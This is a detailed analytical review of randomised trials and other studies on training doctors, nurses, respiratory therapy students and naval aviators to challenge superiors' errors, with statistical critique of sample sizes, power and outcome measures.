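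Two to four weeks later, each participant took part in a simulated life-threatening crisis in which a confederate played the specialist. The specialist made a clearly wrong decision at six points. Two raters, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the recordings in random order on the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale. The confederate did not know the groups either, which matters because an actor who expects a challenge may pause for it.

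The investigators also hid the purpose of the test from participants until the debriefing. This was clearly better than announcing it, but it may have worked less well in the group taught to challenge superiors. A trainee who has recently had that lesson can probably guess what the researchers want to see when a specialist makes one obvious mistake after another. A trainee who has only had a life-support lesson is more likely to think the test is about life support. If so, some of the difference between the groups would come from trainees recognising the exercise.

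The Singapore comparison also tests something different from Friedman and colleagues' study. The trained group in Singapore received extra teaching on top of the life-support session, so a better score could come from the general crisis training, the lesson on challenging or the additional attention. Friedman and colleagues gave their comparison group teamwork training, which makes it easier to credit the specific lesson. The Singapore design would be more useful for deciding whether a hospital should add the whole package to its existing timetable.

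The main outcome was the "best" response at the six challenge opportunities, which could mean the best remark at each opportunity or the single best remark in the whole scenario. These two measures can give very different results. Suppose a junior has a 30% chance of making a firm challenge at each opportunity, independently of the others. The chance of at least one firm challenge in six is then 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. If training raised the chance at each opportunity to 50%, the chance of at least one would rise only to about 98%. A score based on the single best remark would therefore make untrained juniors look fairly reliable and hide half of the improvement. Real chances are unlikely to be independent, since a junior who stays silent once will often stay silent again, but the score would still be distorted in the same direction.

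The trial was also small, with 12 or 13 people in each group. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was very large, about 1.2 standard deviations or more, so it would probably have missed an ordinary benefit.

Veeva's *Crisis resource management improvement through intellectual questioning of authority*, another copy of the registration, lists the same enrolment. The last participant finished in November 2020, and the investigators last updated the entry in March 2021, marking the trial as completed. They posted no results there and seem not to have published a journal article. Researchers are less likely to publish null findings, so the lack of results is slightly discouraging, but a trial of 25 people that ended during a pandemic could have gone unpublished for many other reasons. Whatever the trial found, a sample this small would hardly change a pooled estimate.

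More recent trials have mostly studied other professions. *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up* (2024) enrolled respiratory therapy students in Canada. Unlike the Singapore team, its researchers told participants that the study was meant to improve their speaking-up skills. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) studied newly qualified nurses and was quasi-experimental, so the researchers did not allocate people to training at random.

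The virtual-reality study cites a review by Lee and colleagues in which East Asian nurses, working in hierarchical organisations, preferred formal reporting systems to confronting a colleague directly. A report filed after the shift comes too late to help a patient during a crisis. The missing Singapore result could have given some indication of whether a short lesson makes juniors in an Asian hospital more likely to challenge a senior directly, although the participants were doctors and medical students rather than nurses.

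### Obvious errors, early tests and an audience

In all these studies, the senior makes a serious mistake that a competent junior ought to recognise. That is reasonable for a first test, because a junior who stays silent about a subtle error may simply have missed it. But an obvious error also removes one of the main reasons for silence. Clinicians writing about the two-challenge rule on the medical blog KevinMD (2013) list fear of being wrong and concern for one's reputation among the barriers to speaking up, and Okuyama and colleagues found that health professionals hesitate when they feel they don't know enough. A trainee who can see that the patient is running out of oxygen and that the treatment isn't helping has much less reason to fear being wrong than the first officer of Flight 90, who doubted the readings and then doubted his own judgement.

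*Improved recognition of ineffective chest compressions* (2017) used a less obvious error. The study randomly assigned people to a brief CRM lesson or a lesson on ethics, then had tutors perform chest compressions in a simulation, some deliberately at the wrong depth or rate. To check that the errors were consistent, the researchers measured the tutors' correct and incorrect compressions before each scenario and found that the tutors followed their instructions closely.

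Trainees got better at recognising the bad compressions after CRM training. Their scores on a questionnaire about leadership behaviour, which the researchers used to assess communication, also rose by 4.5 points in the CRM group and 2.0 in the ethics group (p = 0.01), a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. So a short course may help people notice errors as well as voice them, at least if it teaches them to monitor a colleague's work and not only what to say.

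Scenarios in which the senior is always wrong at the scored moments also cannot penalise a needless challenge. In the Singapore scenario, a junior who objected to everything the specialist did would have scored very well. On a ward, most of a consultant's decisions are sound. Suppose that 20 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, and that a trained junior challenges 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others. That junior makes 16 useful challenges and 49 needless ones. The needless ones may be harmless when there is time to explain, but during an emergency each takes a few seconds and may make the senior less willing to listen to the next. To find out whether training improves juniors' judgement or only makes them readier to object, researchers would need scenarios that include correct but odd-looking decisions.

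The tests also came soon after the teaching. Pian-Smith's trainees used the script in their next scenario, and the Singapore investigators planned a gap of two to four weeks. Testing after a few weeks is a fair way to find out whether people remember a lesson, but it gives little evidence about whether a resident would use the script if they first needed it a year later, on a night shift, with a consultant who had never heard of it.

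KevinMD's list of barriers includes fear of a negative evaluation and respect for the relationship between teacher and student. On the ward, both discourage trainees from speaking up, because the senior whose decision is in question may also write their assessment. In a simulation run by people who teach speaking up, both encourage trainees to challenge the senior, because staying silent looks bad. Hiding the purpose of the simulation, as in Singapore, weakens this effect without removing it. Participants still knew they were being watched, since anyone who refused video recording could not take part.

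Researchers who study hierarchy seem well aware that trainees fear being assessed even in a simulator. In *Facing hierarchy* (2022), eight obstetrics residents in Canada went through a scenario in which a supervisor made a clearly dangerous decision, and then gave interviews about it. The person who asked for their consent had no role in assessing them, and they did not know the interviewer. These precautions make honest answers more likely, but they also remove some of the pressure that makes it hard to contradict a real supervisor.

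Juniors also speak up outside simulations. In one study that Okuyama and colleagues reviewed, 74 to 78% of residents and senior physicians could recall an incident in which a resident had spoken up to prevent harm. This figure can't serve as a baseline for judging a course, because people remember successful interventions and nobody can count the times a resident had a doubt and kept quiet.

Trainees whose challenges are ignored also have more freedom to act in a simulator than in a hospital. On the modified scale, a trainee earns the top score for trying to take over the case, even if the attempt fails. The attempt has no real consequences in a simulation, but the writers on KevinMD note that doctors may disagree about whether a trainee should ever take control from a supervising physician. They suggest calling a mentor, an administrator or another senior who can step in instead, which would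 make the last step of the script another appeal rather than a takeover.

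## Two randomised trials that found no overall effect

The anaesthesia trainees were still learning their jobs, and most of them took the test in a simulator soon after the lesson. Two randomised trials taught much the same techniques to qualified staff, one to practising anaesthesiologists and the other to nurses on maternity wards. In neither trial did the people who learned to speak up do significantly better overall than those who learned something else. Each trial had only about 70 participants, which limits how small an effect it could have detected.

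### Practising anaesthesiologists in Boston

Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, report an experiment that ran at a simulation centre in Boston from March 2008 to February 2011. The 71 participants were fully trained specialists from five local hospitals. They were attending a mandatory course on crisis management, so they had not come because of an interest in speaking up.

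Thirty-five of them took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the test scenario. The other 36, the control group, had an unrelated lesson on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before the scenario and took the workshop afterwards. According to the trial's registration, Mass General Brigham's *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the workshop covered the reasons for speaking up, conversational techniques, a short guide to what to say, and role-play. The copy of the registration in Syfrah (2014) names the techniques as the two-challenge rule and advocacy paired with inquiry.

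The scenario contained three events that called for a challenge. The surgeon fell asleep during the operation, a nurse switched on a speakerphone inappropriately, and a fellow anaesthesiologist ordered the wrong treatment for a venous air embolism, in which air enters a vein and can stop the heart from pumping properly. Trained raters judged whether each participant spoke up. The two groups did not differ significantly in any event.

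The test conditions favoured the workshop group. They had practised the techniques shortly before the test, knew that the case was a simulation, and could guess that the surgeon was dozing off to prompt a challenge. These conditions should have widened the gap between the groups, so finding no gap is stronger evidence against an effect than it would be in a harder test. However, the CPR lesson may have slightly helped the control group, because it covered resuscitation steps and medications, which could have made the wrong treatment order easier to spot.

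O'Donovan and McAuliffe report that only 25% of participants spoke up to the colleague who gave that order, and that participants were also less likely to speak up to the nurse. Pian-Smith's trainees were less likely to speak up to the nurse too, but in this trial the nurse's mistake, which involved a speakerphone, was also fairly minor. Each confederate made a different mistake, so nobody can separate the effect of who made it from the effect of how dangerous or obvious it was.

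These participants were specialists, not juniors. The colleague was their equal, the surgeon was a specialist in another field, and the nurse would normally have had less authority than they did. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a script helps a junior contradict a superior. But it suggests that rank is only part of the difficulty, because most of these specialists failed to correct someone of their own standing.

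Raemer and colleagues also analysed what participants said in the debriefing. The five hurdles they mentioned most often were uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of other people on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for the person's experience, and the repercussions they expected. The five things they most often said helped were realising that they faced a speaking-up problem, having a guide to what to say, being certain about the consequences of speaking up, familiarity with the person, and getting a second opinion or help.

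Participants listed familiarity as both a hurdle and a help, which is believable, because telling a friend that the dose is wrong is easier but also more awkward. The other hurdles concern judging the problem or deciding to speak. None concerns finding the right words, which is the main thing a script supplies, though participants did name the guide as a help. The lists have a weakness, because people were explaining their own silence to instructors after the event, when "I wasn't sure" is easier to admit than "I didn't want a row".

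The sponsor submitted the trial's registration in June 2014, more than three years after the experiment ended, and it lists an enrolment of 310 but describes 71 participants. Late registration is a concern mainly when researchers report a success, since they could have picked the outcome that worked. It is a smaller concern here because they reported no overall effect.

### Nurses who took a staged case for real

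The other trial tested nurses on their own wards without telling them (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018, *Simulation-Based Education to Train Learners to "Speak Up" in the Clinical Environment*). Seventy nurses from labour and delivery units and postpartum units, which care for mothers after the birth, completed the study.

All participants first trained on abnormal vital signs, such as a dangerous blood pressure or heart rate, and rated their own assertiveness. The researchers then randomly assigned them, separately for each type of unit, to one of two simulation courses. One taught assertiveness, advocacy, the CUS phrases and the two-challenge rule. The other taught I-PASS, a checklist for handing a patient over to a colleague.

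The researchers staged an encounter at the nurses' workplace, which the nurses believed was real, in which each nurse learned of a patient's abnormal vital signs. Two raters who had taken no part in the teaching, and did not know which course each nurse had taken, scored the response on the five-point Advocacy-Inquiry Scale.

Giving both groups the lesson on vital signs was sensible, since it made nurses less likely to stay silent simply because they didn't recognise a dangerous reading.

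The nurses' belief matters because it removes a weakness of the simulator studies, where participants know that somebody is watching and that nobody will hold a challenge against them on the next shift. A nurse at work has no warning of a problem, may be busy with something else, and will have to work with the same colleagues again.

Realism does not always lower scores, because a nurse who believes a patient is in danger has a reason to speak up that a manikin cannot provide. But when nurses think a case is real, their scores are a better guide to what they do on an ordinary day. In Kirkpatrick's terms, such scores come close to measuring behaviour.

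Both groups scored low, with an average of 2.00 for the trained nurses and 1.65 for the nurses from the handover course (P = 0.10). On this scale, 1 is silence and 2 is an oblique remark. The table shows the results by unit, with the number of nurses in brackets. The last column gives the standardised mean difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, with its 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well).

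| Nurses | Speaking-up course | Handover course | P | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.00 (34) | 1.65 (36) | 0.10 | 0.38 (−0.09 to 0.86) |
| Postpartum | 1.97 (16) | 1.25 (22) | 0.007 | 0.94 (0.26 to 1.62) |
| Labour and delivery | 2.06 (18) | 2.29 (14) | 0.49 | −0.25 (−0.95 to 0.45) |

The postpartum nurses' gain was large by the usual conventions, and the labour nurses did not gain at all. Subgroup results like this deserve suspicion, because researchers can nearly always find some subgroup that did well in a disappointing trial. This one is more credible than most because Oner and colleagues allocated nurses within each type of unit from the start, so they did not pick the division after seeing the data. They also tested whether the effect differed between units (P = 0.02).

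The comparison is still between 16 nurses and 22, and it depends heavily on how quiet the 22 were. Their average of 1.25 on a scale that begins at 1 means most of them said nothing. If chance put a few unusually silent nurses into that group, the benefit of the course would look larger than it is.

Even if the gain is real, it may be too small to matter to patients, and Oner and colleagues call its clinical significance uncertain. The average for postpartum nurses rose from near silence to a hint. Scores varied far more among the trained nurses than the untrained ones (standard deviation 1.07 against 0.43). If seven of the 16 trained nurses had scored 1, four had scored 2, three had scored 3 and two had scored 4, the average and spread would almost exactly match the published figures. Other patterns are possible, but in this one a few nurses challenge clearly after the course and nearly half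 still say nothing.

The comparison course may have hidden part of the benefit. I-PASS teaches nurses to state how ill the patient is, list what needs doing and plan for what might go wrong, and a nurse who does this when a patient's readings are abnormal is already partly speaking up. Like Friedman and colleagues' study, the trial compared a lesson on challenging with another lesson on communication. The speaking-up course might show a larger benefit when compared with no course at all.

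The mix of nurses, by contrast, made the difference between the groups larger. Labour nurses made up 18 of the 34 people in the speaking-up group but only 14 of the 36 in the handover group, where they spoke up much more than postpartum nurses did. With the same mix in both groups, the overall difference would have been about 0.29 points on the scale instead of 0.35.

This was the original scale, without the extra level for taking over, so it could not record a veto. A nurse who bypassed a reluctant colleague and called an emergency team could not have received a separate score for doing so.

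### How large an effect 70 people can reveal

A P value of 0.10 means that if the two courses worked equally well, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten. It does not show that they work equally well. The confidence interval is more useful here, and it runs from slightly below zero (a trivial harm) to above 0.8 (a large benefit). The middle of that range is a small-to-medium benefit, which fits the data better than no benefit does.

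The interval is so wide because the trial was small. Two groups of 35 will differ somewhat by chance even if the training does nothing. The typical size of that chance difference, called the standard error, is about √(2/35), or 0.24 standard deviations. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 0.47 standard deviations. The nurses' result of 0.38 was below this threshold.

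A true effect of exactly 0.47 standard deviations would reach significance only half the time, because chance would push the observed result below the threshold as often as above it. Researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. That requires a true effect 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in all, which is about 0.67 standard deviations. The next table applies the same arithmetic to other effects.

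| True effect, in standard deviations | Chance of a significant result with 35 per group | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 13% | about 390 |
| 0.38 | 36% | about 110 |
| 0.50 | 55% | about 64 |
| 0.58 | 68% | about 48 |
| 0.67 | 80% | about 35 |
| 0.80 | 92% | about 26 |

The best single estimate from the nurses' trial is that the speaking-up course improves scores by 0.38. If that is the true effect, a repeat of the same size would miss it nearly two times out of three. The row for 0.58 shows roughly the effect on behaviour that researchers get when they pool many studies. A trial of this size would miss an effect that large about one time in three, and two such trials would both miss it about one time in ten. Two null results therefore make an effect of 0.58 in qualified staff somewhat less likely, but they are not very surprising if the effect is nearer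 0.4.

The Boston trial is harder to put on this scale because its raters made a yes-or-no judgement about each event, but the same reasoning works with percentages. Suppose 25% of anaesthesiologists would correct their colleague without training. With groups of 35 and 36 people, the workshop would have had to raise that share to about 57% for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If it had raised the share to 45%, which would please most hospitals, the trial would have missed the improvement more often than not.

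Neither trial proves that the training does nothing. Raemer and colleagues conclude that an educational intervention alone was "ineffective". Their data don't justify so strong a conclusion, although they are right that the workshop did not transform anyone's behaviour. An effect large enough for a hospital to rely on would probably have shown up in at least one of the trials.

### Too little training, the wrong people, or a limit of scripts

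Many readers of these trials conclude that the courses were too short. AHRQ's summary of the Boston trial says that changing safety culture needs more intensive interventions. Fifty minutes is at the low end for speaking-up programmes. *Systematically analyzing behavior change techniques used in 44 interventions*, a review of programmes against unprofessional behaviour among healthcare staff, lists some that range from one 45-minute session to eight sessions of at least two hours, and another that ran daily for ten days.

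The failure of a one-hour course is no evidence that a 16-hour course would work, though it is reasonable to guess that the longer one would do more. To find out, researchers would have to allocate people at random to short and long versions of the same course. In Pian-Smith's study, which Raemer also worked on, trainees improved after a lesson that fitted into a single debriefing. Either a short lesson can work on some people or the improvement came partly from practice, and neither explanation supports the claim that the Boston course failed because it was too short. Hospitals that teach these scripts to busy staff are more likely to find an hour than two working days, so a null result for an hour is useful to them whatever a longer course might achieve.

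Perhaps qualified staff had little left to learn because they already spoke up. The nurses' trial offers some support for this. Labour nurses scored higher than postpartum nurses without the course and gained nothing from it. They presumably deal with sudden emergencies more often, which may have taught them to be blunter. After the course, postpartum nurses scored about the same as labour nurses, which is consistent with the course mainly helping people who started out quiet.

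But "already speaking up" overstates how assertive the labour nurses were. Their score of 2.29 out of 5 was only a little above an oblique remark, so they had plenty of room to improve. So did the Boston specialists, if three quarters of them let a colleague's wrong order pass. Experienced people may instead have settled habits about when to speak up. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe speaking-up behaviour as deeply rooted and doubt that education alone can change it. Someone who has spent 15 years learning when it is worth correcting a colleague is unlikely to drop those habits after one workshop, whereas a trainee may not have formed them yet.

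Scripts may also address the wrong part of the problem. Taylor and colleagues (2024, *Advances in Simulation*) call programmes built on challenge scripts "largely unsuccessful", partly because they overlook the team leader's role in making it safe to challenge authority. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* reports, from debriefings of a simulated patient discharge, that the behaviour of both the speaker and the receiver affected how the message came across. It recommends that courses train the two equally and include rehearsal of easy and difficult conversations.

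This explanation fits the hurdles that the anaesthesiologists named, since expected repercussions and respect for experience depend on other people. It also fits the nurses' results. In the handover group, labour nurses outscored postpartum nurses by 1.04 points, about three times the overall gap between the two courses. Where nurses worked seems to have mattered more than which course they took. But nurses were not randomly assigned to units, and bolder nurses may choose to work in labour and delivery.

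The argument about receivers also has a gap, because the raters in both trials scored what the speaker did. A dismissive senior could not lower a score simply by ignoring a good challenge. The senior could affect it only through the speaker's expectations, or by ending the discussion before the speaker could try again. Such expectations take years to form and probably outlast a workshop. But when researchers staged a strict superior and an inclusive one for anaesthesia trainees, the trainees challenged both about equally, so a friendlier senior in the room may not be enough to change those expectations either.

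## Respiratory therapy students six months after training

If juniors form their expectations of superiors over years, a programme that runs through a student's whole education might do more than a workshop. Some incidental evidence for this comes from *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, a Canadian trial that Efrem Violato and colleagues designed to test a short computer exercise. The trial tested the same students twice, months apart, which none of the experiments described so far did.

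Respiratory therapists manage patients' breathing and often assist while an anaesthesiologist inserts a breathing tube, so they are well placed to notice if the procedure is going wrong.

### A computer exercise added to a course

Violato and colleagues approached the whole second-year class at two colleges, the Southern Alberta Institute of Technology (SAIT) in Calgary and the Northern Alberta Institute of Technology in Edmonton. Of the 60 students, 52 took part. All of them had classroom teaching on speaking up for patients, including the CUS phrases.

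Before that teaching, 25 randomly chosen students also worked through an on-screen simulation. They played a respiratory therapist treating a patient with a severe asthma attack while the doctor kept brushing them off. To finish, they had to pick the CUS phrases, and they could try again after a wrong choice. The other 27, the control group, went straight to personality questionnaires.

The first test took place about two weeks after the virtual simulation, with a manikin and a confederate. The student walked in on a senior anaesthesiologist who was starting a third attempt to insert a breathing tube while the patient's oxygen level fell. The anaesthesiologist ignored the student's first challenge and answered the second with, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." To succeed, the student had to make three explicit, direct challenges within three minutes, in any wording.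 This is a strict standard, since a student who objected clearly twice and then gave up failed.

Of the 50 students with usable results, 37 succeeded. The success rate was 70% for the controls (19 of 27) and 78% for the students who had done the virtual simulation (18 of 23). The article reports 51% for the control group and 49% for the simulation group, but these are shares of the 37 successful students, not success rates.

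Chance could easily produce that gap (p = 0.53). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 percentage points worse with the virtual simulation to 32 points better. With groups this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the simulation raised the success rate from 70% to about 97%. There was also little room for improvement in Calgary, where 10 of the 11 controls succeeded.

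Violato and colleagues conclude that single speaking-up interventions "continue to appear to be ineffective", but their design could not show this. Every student had the classroom teaching, and nearly three quarters then met a demanding standard. Without an untaught group for comparison, it is unclear how much the course contributed to that result. The trial tested only whether adding a computer exercise to the course helps, and it was too small to answer that with much confidence.

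The virtual simulation may have made students more likely to use the script. In the first test, 17 of the 22 students who had done the simulation used at least one CUS phrase, compared with 13 of 26 controls (p = 0.052). But the separate counts for the two schools add up to 16 and 11, which would make the difference just significant (p = 0.03), so whether the difference is significant depends on how the raters classified a few students.

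Few students used CUS as an escalating sequence, and only two used all three phrases. Successful students said "concerned" 19 times, "safety" 11 times and "uncomfortable" 5 times. Eight of the 35 successful students with usable recordings used none of the phrases, so a firm challenge did not require the script.

### The second test

The researchers had planned to repeat the test six months after the virtual simulation, but because the two colleges had different timetables, it took place three to six months after, when the students had been on clinical placements. In the new scenario, a doctor was placing a line (a thin tube) in a patient's artery while the student checked the ventilator. The doctor broke sterile technique three times, each time more obviously, first by wearing unclean gloves, then by laying the line on a non-sterile pad and reusing it, and finally by throwing the line in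 the garbage and taking it out again. The doctor politely dismissed the first two challenges and gave way at the third.

| Students who succeeded | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual simulation | 18 of 23 (78%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Control | 19 of 27 (70%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Calgary | 19 of 20 (95%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Edmonton | 18 of 30 (60%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| All | 37 of 50 (74%) | 19 of 34 (56%) |

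The virtual simulation made no difference this time. The article gives 56% for the controls and 44% for the simulation group, but the simulation group's 9 of 16 is also 56%. Only three of the 34 students used any CUS phrase.

The drop from 74% to 56% could be chance rather than forgetting, although Violato and colleagues report it as significant (p = 0.04). Their test compares each student's two results, so it depends only on the students who changed. Nine succeeded the first time and failed the second, and three did the reverse. Those counts give p = 0.08 with the usual version of the test and 0.15 with the exact version, which suits small numbers better.

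Even a definite decline would be weak evidence of forgetting, because the second test was a different task. In the first, a nurse had told the student that the anaesthesiologist was in trouble, and the falling oxygen level made the danger obvious. In the second, the patient was stable, the doctor was courteous, and the student had a job to do at the ventilator. Violato and colleagues chose a new scenario to see whether the skill transferred and to stop students from recognising the exercise. They suggest that students may have thought CUS was out of place in a calm situation. If half the students had done the arterial line scenario first and the breathing tube scenario second, the researchers could have separated the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

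A third of the students had also dropped out, apparently mostly because of scheduling. This may matter less than it seems, because 12 of the 16 who left had succeeded in the first test (75%), nearly the same rate as among those who stayed (25 of 34, or 74%). The students who left may still have differed in ways that only a later test would show.

In the second test, when the doctor took the line out of the garbage, four students, all from Calgary, gently put their hands on the doctor's hands or arms. This is the clearest case in these experiments of juniors physically trying to stop a superior rather than only challenging them. Some Calgary students took the test in pairs, which may have made it easier to intervene.

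### What lasts after other courses

In the earlier *A longitudinal study on the impact of simulation on positive deviance*, Violato (2022) interviewed advanced care paramedics and respiratory therapists who had moved into practice after simulation training in speaking up. Positive deviance here means preventing harm by departing from what the people around you accept. The interviewees valued high-impact simulations and stressed the importance of experience.

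Interviews cannot establish the "lasting effects" that AHRQ's summary attributes to the training. A tense simulation is easy to remember, so participants may sincerely credit it for later behavior that owes more to temperament or a supportive workplace. The emphasis on experience also fits poorly with the later trial, in which months of clinical placement did not help the Edmonton students catch up with the Calgary students.

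*Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) compared two ways of teaching newly qualified nurses in South Korea the two-challenge rule and CUS. Eighteen nurses spent 200 minutes on a programme that included practising the techniques in four virtual-reality scenarios. Another 18 had 110 minutes of lecture, video and discussion. The virtual-reality group's attitudes to working with doctors improved more and were still better after six weeks.

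Their ratings of how clearly they communicated rose immediately after the course, but the gain was no longer significant by six weeks. The lecture group's ratings also rose and stayed up. The groups did not differ significantly in these ratings at any point, or in the number of mistakes and near misses they reported at six weeks (p = 0.87).

These nurses rated themselves on a scale adapted from one for observers. The researchers suggest that nurses who had seen the consequences of their words in virtual reality may have judged their own communication more harshly. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given for any disappointing score. The researchers recommend booster sessions before six weeks but did not test any.

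Research on related skills suggests that people retain the skills they have a chance to use. *Developing an educational blueprint for surgical handover curricula*, a review of training in handing over patients, describes students who improved after a workshop but had lost the gain by the follow-up test, while doctors already working in clinical roles kept theirs. The reviewers point out that the students had not started work and had nowhere to practise. Speaking up may be harder to maintain through practice at work, because a doctor hands over patients every day but may go weeks without seeing a senior make a dangerous mistake.

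### Looking at the error without seeing it

While scoring the second test, the raters noticed that some silent students did not seem to be suppressing an objection. They looked straight at the doctor during a breach of sterile technique, or adjusted the non-sterile pad when the doctor asked. In the debriefing they could not remember the breach. Once the instructor described it, almost all of them could explain why it was wrong.

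Violato and colleagues attribute this partly to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because they are concentrating on another task and do not expect it. The students were focused on the ventilator and had no reason to expect a doctor to reuse something from the garbage. If the explanation is right, these students had no concern to voice.

The scores fit this account fairly well. Students who did not succeed averaged 1.27 on the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale, so most of them said nothing. Someone who sees an error but is nervous about raising it would at least sometimes hint at it. Only five of the 34 students identified the unclean gloves, and six identified the pad.

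The evidence on attention is still informal, because the researchers had not planned to study it, did not track where students were looking, and noticed the pattern while watching the recordings. Students who saw the doctor reach into the garbage and kept quiet would also have a good reason to say afterwards that they had not seen it. An experimenter could distinguish them from students who missed the breach by stopping the scenario just after it and asking what the doctor had done, before the students knew that it mattered.

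Four of the 22 Edmonton students identified the gloves and five the pad, compared with one of the 12 Calgary students for each. However, nine of the Calgary students identified the garbage can, compared with six from Edmonton. So the Calgary students were no more likely to spot a subtle breach, but a much larger share of them acted on the blatant one. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a college can make students more willing to challenge errors without making them better at noticing them.

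### One instructor in Calgary

The largest difference in the trial was between the schools. In the first test, 19 of 20 Calgary students succeeded, compared with 18 of 30 in Edmonton (p = 0.006). The Calgary students also took less time (70 seconds on average, compared with 89) and asked fewer questions (about 3, compared with 4.5). The usual conversion from an odds ratio puts the gap in success at about 1.4 standard deviations, though the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.6.

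The researchers had not expected this, so they asked the Calgary staff what might explain it. The staff described an instructor who ran many of the simulations and had emphasised and practised speaking up with students from the start of the programme. Nobody in Edmonton had a similar role. Violato and colleagues compare this to the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's two-sigma problem, which is that students with a personal tutor do about two standard deviations better than students in an ordinary class, but schools need a cheaper way to get the same result. They argue that challenging a superior is as advanced a skill as inserting a breathing tube and needs the same close teaching.

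This explanation is plausible and fits the 1996 student experiment on practice and feedback. But the researchers looked for it after seeing the result, through informal conversations, and they describe the observation as anecdotal. They did not randomly assign students to the two schools, which also differed in other ways.

One such difference was that three men played the anaesthesiologist in Edmonton and three women in Calgary. In a simulated life-threatening emergency, Pattni, Bould and Hayter (2017), in *Gender, power and leadership*, found that respiratory therapists were more likely to speak up when the anaesthesiologist leading the intubation was a woman. Violato and colleagues doubt that this matters here, because two earlier studies with their own scenario found no such effect and the immediate danger to the patient probably overrides it. The second reason is weak, since the patient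 in Pattni and colleagues' scenario was also in immediate danger. However, two of the Calgary actors came across as slightly more overbearing than one of the Edmonton actors, which should have made the Calgary students' task harder.

The raters also had to judge what counted as a direct challenge. They did not know which students had done the virtual simulation, but two of the three worked at the Calgary college and could presumably recognise their own students. All three initially agreed on only 33 of the 50 recordings from the first test, and they settled the rest afterwards. Judgement calls probably do not account for the whole gap between 95% and 60%, but independent raters would have removed the doubt.

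SAIT's *Speaking up and speaking out* (2025), an article in the college's magazine about two of the researchers, makes the claim more firmly. It reports as a finding of the trial that students learned speaking up best when an instructor or mentor demonstrated it repeatedly, but the trial did not test this. The article also describes the method more narrowly than the original account, in which the instructor practised speaking up with the students. The difference matters to a college that wants to copy the method, because showing students a good example is much cheaper than having them rehearse with feedback.

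No study described here has compared sustained mentoring with a single course in a randomised trial. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a review of training in a related field, found that several gains had faded by six months. It suggests that refresher sessions, feedback and supervised practice may help, but the studies it covers cannot show which works best. A convincing trial of mentoring for speaking up would need mentors at many schools, because with one instructor at one school, the effect of the mentoring can't be separated from other features of the school.

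Violato and colleagues expect that having an existing staff member champion speaking up would be simpler and cheaper than most interventions. That is probably true for a college that already employs someone like the Calgary instructor. It is much less certain that a college could get the same results by giving the job to someone who had never shown much interest in it.

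## Safety attitudes and accident rates among US naval aviators

The experiments so far could not measure real accident rates, but the US Navy records every serious accident, which it calls a mishap. It has also trained its aviators in crew resource management (CRM) since the late 1980s, and rank probably matters more in its crews than in an airline cockpit. Assertiveness is one of the seven skills the programme teaches. Aviators have classroom training every year, and an instructor assesses their CRM in a real or simulated flight. The current rules are in the U.S. Navy's *Navy and Marine Corps Crew Resource Management Program* (2024).

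Paul O'Connor, who led the study of interns in Galway, also led an evaluation of the naval programme. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined aviators' reactions, their knowledge and attitudes, and the mishap rate, which cover three of Kirkpatrick's four levels. It did not measure the remaining level, behaviour.

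### What aviators thought and knew

The evidence on reactions comes from a safety survey that squadrons complete regularly. Between 2000 and 2008, aviators gave 51,570 responses to the statement "My command's CRM program is helping to improve mission performance and safety." The average was 4.1 out of 5, and about 83% of responses were 4 or 5. The share was 85% across all the questions in the survey, so aviators liked the CRM programme about as much as everything else they were asked about.

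In the early 2000s, crews of tactical jets, especially senior officers, were less enthusiastic about the course than other crews. By 2003 their answers were closer to the others'. O'Connor and colleagues attribute the change to work done in 2000 to adapt the course to jets, which is plausible.

In the knowledge test, 172 aviators answered ten multiple-choice questions, two of which the researchers later discarded. The average score was 73%, with junior officers at 74% and senior officers at 73%. The aviators had not prepared or just finished a course, so the score reflects what they remembered. Nearly half missed a question on situation awareness, and nearly half missed one on decision making.

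A score of 73% is hard to interpret without knowing what untrained people would get. O'Connor (2011) provides a rough baseline in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of bridge resource management training*. He gave a similar test to naval aviators and to officers who run the Navy's ships, some of whom had taken a maritime version of CRM. Aviators averaged 69%, ship's officers with the maritime course 55%, and ship's officers without it 50%. So an untrained officer could probably answer about half the questions. The gap between aviators and the untrained group is large, but the untrained group had only 24 people, and people who become aviators may differ from those who become ship's officers.

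### Attitudes to challenging a senior

O'Connor and colleagues adapted a questionnaire that airlines use and gave it to aviators in 2008 and 2009. They report 553 respondents in the abstract and 526 in the method section. The questionnaire had 31 statements, including "junior aviators should not question the aircraft commander in emergencies". They combined the answers into four scores, for one's own stress, the stress of others, communication, and the responsibilities of command.

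The researchers describe attitudes to communication and command as "very favourable" across all ranks, and say that aviators recognise the need to be assertive even with more senior people. They found no significant difference between junior and senior officers on any of the four scores.

However, O'Connor and colleagues do not give the average scores or the answers to individual statements about challenging a senior. Readers cannot tell how many junior officers thought it wrong to question the commander, or whether senior officers disagreed with them. The command score also covers leadership and delegation, so averaging could hide a difference over the right to question a superior. They also removed one of the most relevant statements, "in abnormal situations, I rely on my superiors to tell me what to do", because the answers did not fit their statistical model.

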